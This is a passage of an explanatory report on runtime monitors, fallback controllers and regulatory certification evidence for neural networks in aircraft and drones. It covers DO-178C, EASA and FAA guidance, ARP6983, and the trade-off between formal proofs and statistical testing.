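For an aircraft that steers by camera, the monitor has to detect errors in the network's estimates without knowing the true position. One approach is to use as a monitor the weakest assumption that Păsăreanu and colleagues derived for the taxiing aircraft, which describes the sequences of estimates that are safe. The estimates determine the steering commands, and a model of the aircraft's motion predicts where those commands lead from a known starting point. If the predicted path leads toward the edge, the monitor can raise an alarm, whether a shadow or an attacker caused the errors.

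The prediction becomes less accurate with time. At 5 m/s, a one-degree heading error adds about 9 cm to the position error every second. After 17 seconds the position error is 1.5 m, the furthest Boeing allowed the aircraft to stray from the centre line. The monitor then needs a new position from another sensor.

Comparing the camera with the satellite receiver at every step can still miss an attack. If ordinary errors can reach 1 m for the camera and 3 m for the receiver, the two can disagree by 4 m when nothing is wrong. A monitor that allows a 4 m difference will often miss an attack that shifts the camera's estimate by 2 m.

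*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) works directly with uncertain estimates. For each picture, the perception network returns a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. A program called a shield then permits only actions that are safe in every state in the set. The taxiing test had 15 possible states. If a blurred picture leaves both sides of the runway possible, every turn may be unsafe in at least one state, and the aircraft needs another response, such as stopping. The probability comes from conformal prediction, so it no longer holds if an attacker changes the pictures.

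Other monitors try to detect unfamiliar pictures by measuring how much a picture, or the network's internal response to it, differs from the training data. This can help with weather or runway markings that the training data lacked, but the network can still be right about an unfamiliar picture or wrong about a familiar-looking one. The check described earlier, which rejected 17.9% of TaxiNet's pictures, shows how often such a monitor might interrupt the aircraft. Attackers can also adapt to a monitor, as Xie and colleagues did when they redesigned their umbrella patterns to evade PercepGuard.

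### Needless switching, missing fallbacks and shared failures

A safe switching rule sometimes intervenes when the learned controller was about to turn away by itself. In a corridor 100 m wide, a switching distance of 40 m on each side leaves a strip only 20 m wide in which a drone can fly toward either fence at full speed. Slowing to 5 m/s reduces the switching distance to 15 m, including the 10 m for false positions.

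False alarms add to the problem. A monitor that checks five times a second and gives a false alarm once in 100,000 checks will do so about every five and a half hours. An attacker can also cause a switch to the fallback controller, for instance by forging a position near the fence to stop a delivery.

Desai and colleagues let the programmer choose where the fallback hands back control. If that point is too close to where the fallback takes over, the two controllers may alternate, and if it is too far away, the slower fallback flies for longer than necessary. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) cites a method in which the fallback sends limited information to the learned controller to avoid unnecessary switches. The paper itself proposes a similar exchange between a learned perception system and a simpler safety algorithm.

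Some aircraft have no simple safe action; a fixed-wing drone, for example, cannot stop at a geofence. At 20 m/s and a bank of 30 degrees, it needs about 71 m to turn parallel to a fence that it approaches head-on. Because batteries run out, a fallback controller can keep an aircraft safe indefinitely only if it can land the aircraft. The safe set must therefore contain only states with enough energy left to reach a landing place.

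*DesCert* (2022) describes a fallback in which operators choose, before the flight, rally points where a drone can wait or land in an emergency. This works only if the drone can still find them. An aircraft landing by camera could instead climb away, provided it can do so without the camera. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) addresses a related problem for cars, which can avoid every collision and still be unable to finish a trip. The framework checks in advance whether a command leaves enough budget to reach the required checkpoints and avoid restricted areas.

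The most serious objection is that a single fault can affect the learned controller, the monitor and the fallback together. Duplicating a component does not protect against a flaw that every copy shares. *GURU* (2026) cites experience with digital control systems in nuclear plants, where such software faults are the main concern and using different designs is the established defence. Similarly, using several satellite receivers gives little protection against an attack such as GNSS-WASP, which shifts all their reported positions together.

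Motion sensors do not depend on radio signals, but their position estimate drifts. Suppose a drone stops using its satellite position, and its accelerometers have a constant error of 0.05 m/s². The position error after t seconds is ½ × 0.05 × t², which reaches 10 m after 20 seconds. The drone in the geofence example needs 3.5 seconds to react and stop, so motion sensors could be accurate enough to justify the 10 m margin for an emergency stop, but they could not guide the drone home on a flight of several minutes.

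## What aviation regulators accept as evidence

A proof, a set of test results or a monitored fallback helps get an aircraft into service only if an aviation authority accepts it as evidence of safety. Authorities have decades of experience with conventional software but very little with neural networks. As of December 2026, the main international standard for learned components is still a draft, and European rules were unfinished in September.

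### From hazard to line of code

Approval starts with engineers assessing how severe the consequences would be if a function failed. That severity sets the design assurance level of the function's software. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept DO-178C as the standard for airborne software. The standard requires more evidence at each higher level.

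| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every statement and branch, with each condition shown to affect the outcome on its own |
| B | Hazardous | Every statement and branch |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No requirement |

At levels A to C, developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and they trace the code back to the requirements. Suppose a drone must land when its battery falls below 20%, and one instruction runs only in that case. If no test drains the battery that far, the coverage measurement shows that the instruction never ran. The engineers then have to add a test or find out why the instruction is there.

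DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis. The method must be sound, and the developers must justify its assumptions. A proof about source code counts as evidence about the program on the aircraft only if they also show that compilation preserved the proved property. The seL4 proof, for example, extends to the binary code.

Security has separate standards, DO-326A and its companion DO-356A, which engineers use to identify threats to an aircraft and assign security assurance levels, similar to the safety levels in DO-178C. EASA recognises both as acceptable means of compliance, according to the Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024). The association expects the standards to help protect the software that runs a learned model, but not to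 protect the aircraft completely, because an attacker can also tamper with the training data or the computers used for training.

### Where a trained network breaks the chain

The taxiing network described earlier has more than two million parameters, which are all set together in training. No single parameter implements the requirement to stay within 1.5 m of the centre line, so an engineer can trace the requirement to the network as a whole but not to any part of it.

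Test coverage also fails as evidence for neural networks. According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer), every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can give 100% coverage. If the training data included no runways in rain, there would be no unexecuted "rain" instruction to reveal the omission. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) identifies the remaining question as how to show that training introduced no unintended behaviour.

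Level D avoids much of this difficulty. Cofer describes software at that level as a black box, which developers test against its requirements with very little evidence about how it works inside. They can test a network the same way.

For higher levels, regulators and industry are developing learning assurance, which adds checks on the data, the training process and the trained network. Developers must show that the data represent the conditions of use, keep the test data separate from the training data, and check that the network still behaves correctly after it is converted to run on the aircraft's computer. The last check matters for solver proofs because of the rounding errors described earlier.

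### What EASA asks for

EASA's concept paper of March 2024, which is non-binding guidance for early applicants, gives the most detailed account of where formal methods fit. One objective is to verify a trained network in adverse conditions, such as snow or fog for a camera, and with adversarial inputs. EASA calls formal methods a "promising" way to meet this objective, but notes that they appear limited to local evaluations, which check properties near particular inputs. It also suggests using solvers to find harmful inputs and then retraining the network on them, which can improve the network but doesn't prove anything about the retrained version.

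The paper distinguishes stability under ordinary input variations, such as sensor noise, from robustness under adverse or unusual conditions. Research on adversarial attacks often combines the two. Engineers must check stability across the whole operational design domain, so solver proofs around individual test images can be only part of the evidence.

EASA also sorts systems by the role of the human:

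- Level 1 systems assist a person.
- Level 2 systems cooperate with a person and can act automatically under human oversight.
- Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

The 2024 paper covers only levels 1 and 2. A drone that avoids traffic while a remote pilot supervises could fall under level 2, but one that flies a whole mission unsupervised would be level 3. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed new issue for comment. It adds level 3 and reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used to train many neural flight controllers.

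According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only networks trained offline with labelled examples, and none in software at assurance levels A or B. Being part of a larger system does not by itself lower a network's assurance level. The 2024 paper rules out networks that keep learning in service and restricts unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, to the lowest levels.

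Binding rules are further away. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, partly to implement the EU's AI Act. The proposal sets out general specifications for systems that assist people or cooperate with them, and covers supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by September. EASA plans a second proposal that would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

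Even with agreed objectives, an applicant would not know which proof or test is enough. Werner (2026) notes in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that no regulatory guidelines yet specify the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives on operational design domains and related concepts.

### The FAA and the joint standard

The FAA has started with individual applications instead of a general framework. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, which distinguishes "learned" systems, whose networks stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which continue to adapt. The FAA plans to approve learned systems in less critical roles first. The roadmap identifies drones, experimental aircraft and cargo flights as good places to gain experience because the risks are lower.

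Collins Aerospace and the FAA have already agreed on a method of compliance for a small neural network that Collins built to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots. The FAA recorded the method in an approved issue paper, a document for settling questions that existing rules do not answer. The network replaces an algorithm that needed much more computation, and its function is at level D because the pilot makes the decision. Before the agreement, Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its intended conditions, an account of its training data and process, and test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not mention a proof among this evidence.

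The FAA has also described six characteristics for which it expects applicants to set requirements:

- how closely the outputs match the examples
- how the network behaves inside and outside its intended conditions
- the expected error on new inputs
- the statistical confidence in an output
- how much the output changes when the input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

A solver can prove a limit on the fifth item in the FAA's list if the network is small. The third and fourth items are statistical by definition, so proofs alone cannot satisfy the list.

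Both authorities are helping to write a joint standard, which SAE International calls ARP6983 and its European counterpart EUROCAE calls ED-324. A shared standard would let manufacturers use the same evidence on both sides of the Atlantic, as they do with DO-178C. The draft presented in SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft, but covers only networks trained offline by supervised learning, for functions up to level C.

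The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot. It planned to publish in June 2026, but in December EUROCAE's WG-114 page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. A supporting report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

The draft concentrates on how developers build a network, but the FAA would prefer more emphasis on evaluating the finished network. This preference favours solver proofs in one respect, since they concern the finished network.

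Security is the largest omission. In February 2024, the Aerospace Industries Association urged the committee to include protection against attacks in the first issue. It warned that existing guidance gives no protection against poisoned training data and does not address attackers who extract a model to study it or create conditions that make the system bypass the model. The August 2025 draft still excluded information security, so a manufacturer could follow it in full without testing its network against any of the attacks described earlier. By then the committee had approved a security subgroup, whose separate report is also due at the end of 2026.

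### Small drones and flights beyond visual line of sight

Most small drones do not go through the process described above. In the United States, operators can fly a drone of less than 55 lb (25 kg) within sight under Part 107 rules without an airworthiness certificate. No authority examines the drone's software against DO-178C, whether or not it contains a neural network.

Flights beyond the operator's sight need more evidence because nobody on the ground can see an approaching aircraft. In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules for these flights, Part 108, which would cover drones of up to 1,320 lb. A manufacturer would declare that its drone meets industry standards accepted by the FAA, instead of obtaining a type certificate, the traditional approval of a design. Those standards would then largely determine what the manufacturer must show about a neural network. A final rule may differ.

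The proposal would also require operators to have security procedures that protect their networks, devices and data from unauthorised access. These procedures address intruders who enter through the radio link or the ground station, as the HACMS red team did, but not someone who opens a patterned umbrella in front of the camera, because that attack requires no access to the system.

In the EU, operators usually assess such flights with a method called SORA. It assigns each operation a level from I to VI according to its risk on the ground and in the air, and requires stronger evidence at higher levels. At the top two levels, the aircraft needs a type certificate. A delivery drone with the same perception network may therefore need much less evidence to fly over a sparsely populated area than over a city.

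In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists drone operations among the areas where developers are exploring AI. Neither that paper nor the comparison by Bezzecchi and colleagues mentions an authority approving a learned component for an unmanned aircraft on the basis of formal evidence. The closest case they describe is the altitude adviser, which runs on crewed aircraft.

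### Bearings and a list of evidence

In April 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace published ForMuLA, a joint study of the role of formal methods. They tested the methods on a neural network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so an error does not affect steering, but an overestimate could leave a worn part in service.

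The researchers matched formal methods to EASA's objectives and then applied them to the network. According to Cofer's outline, they checked stability, robustness and monotonicity, using statistical methods alongside to assess the quality of the data. Monotonicity means that the output moves in only one direction as an input increases. For a bearing, one might require that more vibration never lengthens the predicted life. With v for vibration, r for the other inputs and f for the network, that is

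∀v, v′, r (v ≤ v′ → f(v′, r) ≤ f(v, r))

This property is useful because an engineer can justify it from the physics of wear without knowing the exact life of any bearing. It also restricts the network over a range of inputs, whereas a robustness property restricts it only around one example. Neither property makes the estimates accurate.

EASA concludes that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several of its objectives, but the tools need further development to scale to larger networks. The study is good evidence that a regulator can use proofs about a learned component, but weaker evidence about drones, because engineers have no comparable physical rule for how a position estimate should respond to each pixel.

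NASA researchers approached the question from the other end, by listing what an authority should want to see. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, wrote their report to inform the FAA and industry standards. They concentrate on networks that stay fixed after supervised training. For the taxiing aircraft, their list would call for evidence on:

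- the requirements, including the 1.5 m limit and the light and weather in which the aircraft may taxi
- the choice of network and training algorithm, and the network's complexity
- the network's performance during development, after training and in the form that runs on the aircraft
- the conversion of the trained network into that form
- its integration with the steering controller and the rest of the aircraft
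- the checks on each of these items

The last group includes formal methods, which are used to specify, analyse and check properties. The report's example tools include FRET, Copilot and R2U2, which the previous section described.

Agogino and colleagues state that their list is incomplete and does not specify how much evidence is sufficient at each level of criticality. Two applicants could each supply every item, one with a proof covering all permitted inputs and the other with tests on a few thousand images. An authority could not determine from the list alone whether the second applicant had done enough.

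### Proofs, statistics and assurance cases

The case for proof is strongest when a failure would be catastrophic. For large passenger aircraft, the usual target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Engineers would need about three billion flight hours without such a failure to support that rate with 95% confidence by testing alone. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take more than 340 years to log those hours, and the result still would not cover failures caused by an attacker.

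Cofer argues that proof is already practical for some networks. He proposes allowing simple networks even at level A if they have a small number of numerical inputs with known limits. Developers would have to show that the network has no unintended behaviour, using formal methods, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense test data. In his example, the solver Marabou showed that a collision avoidance network from Boeing always turns the aircraft away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction. It also showed that the network does not turn the aircraft away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

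Collins Aerospace has extended this idea from single properties to the network's accuracy, as the abstract of a talk published by MathWorks describes. The method divides the input space into regions and tries to prove for each region R that

∀x ∈ R: |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε

where f is the network, g is the function it approximates and ε is the permitted error. If the proofs cover every region, the limit applies to all inputs, with no probability attached. This suits a network that replaces an existing algorithm to save memory or computing time, because the algorithm defines the right answer. A network that finds a runway in a picture has no such g. Cofer accepts that complex networks, including those for vision, cannot yet meet his conditions.

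Supporters of statistical certification argue that if nobody can write down what a perception network should do, demanding a proof means either banning the network or accepting a proof of something less relevant. A test on real flights includes the actual camera, network and weather, so nobody has to justify a surrogate model. It also measures how often the system fails, which an operator needs to know to compare risks.

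Some statistical guarantees are much more expensive than others. EASA's concept paper asks applicants for a limit on the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's error in development and in service. One classical formula for N training examples is

gap < √((d ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N)

δ is the permitted probability that the limit is wrong, and d measures how many different patterns networks of this type can fit. As a rough illustration, if d were two million, about the number of parameters in the taxiing network, limiting the gap to 1% would require about 250 billion pictures, or more than 260 years of video at 30 frames a second. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for large networks without an unreasonable amount of data.

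Testing the finished network on new pictures takes far fewer of them, because the number needed does not depend on the network's size. About 34,500 independent pictures are enough for the same 1%, by the inequality used in the landing study described earlier. But an error of one in a hundred is much too high for a critical function.

Adding a monitor allows a less strict failure target for the network. If the monitor catches 999 of every 1,000 dangerous failures, the network can fail once in a million hours and the aircraft still meets the target of one in a billion. Three million hours without a failure would support the network's rate, and the fleet of a thousand aircraft would fly those hours in about four months. The calculation works only if the monitor is as likely to catch the network's failures in service as in the tests, and an attack that makes the network fail and the monitor miss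 the failure would remove the benefit.

Engineers can use both kinds of evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that breaks a claim about the whole aircraft into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. Resolute, the HACMS tool that traced the path of commands through a design, produced such arguments. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that work on the joint standard also drew on AMLAS, a guide to assuring machine learning in autonomous systems, and UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products.

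For the taxiing aircraft, the main claim might be that it stays on the runway in daylight. A closed-loop proof could show that it does so as long as the network's estimate is accurate to within one metre. Flight data could show how often the estimate is that accurate, and tests of a monitor could show that the aircraft stops when the estimate is less accurate. The seL4 proof could support the claim that an intruder in another partition cannot alter the picture. No single item is enough, and an assessor can see from the argument where each one is needed.

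A convincing assurance case can still omit a hazard. The people who write it usually want the aircraft approved, and no solver checks whether they have listed every threat. A minimum standard of evidence for each claim would help, but regulators have not yet set one for learned components.

The argument for proof is stronger for networks with a few inputs and a known correct answer, and regulators could reasonably extend approvals above level C on that basis. For perception, an assurance case is more realistic, provided that it accounts for an attacker. If someone lays a white strip beside the centre line, the flight data in the taxiing example no longer apply, and the claim depends on whether the monitor can detect the error without relying on the same camera.
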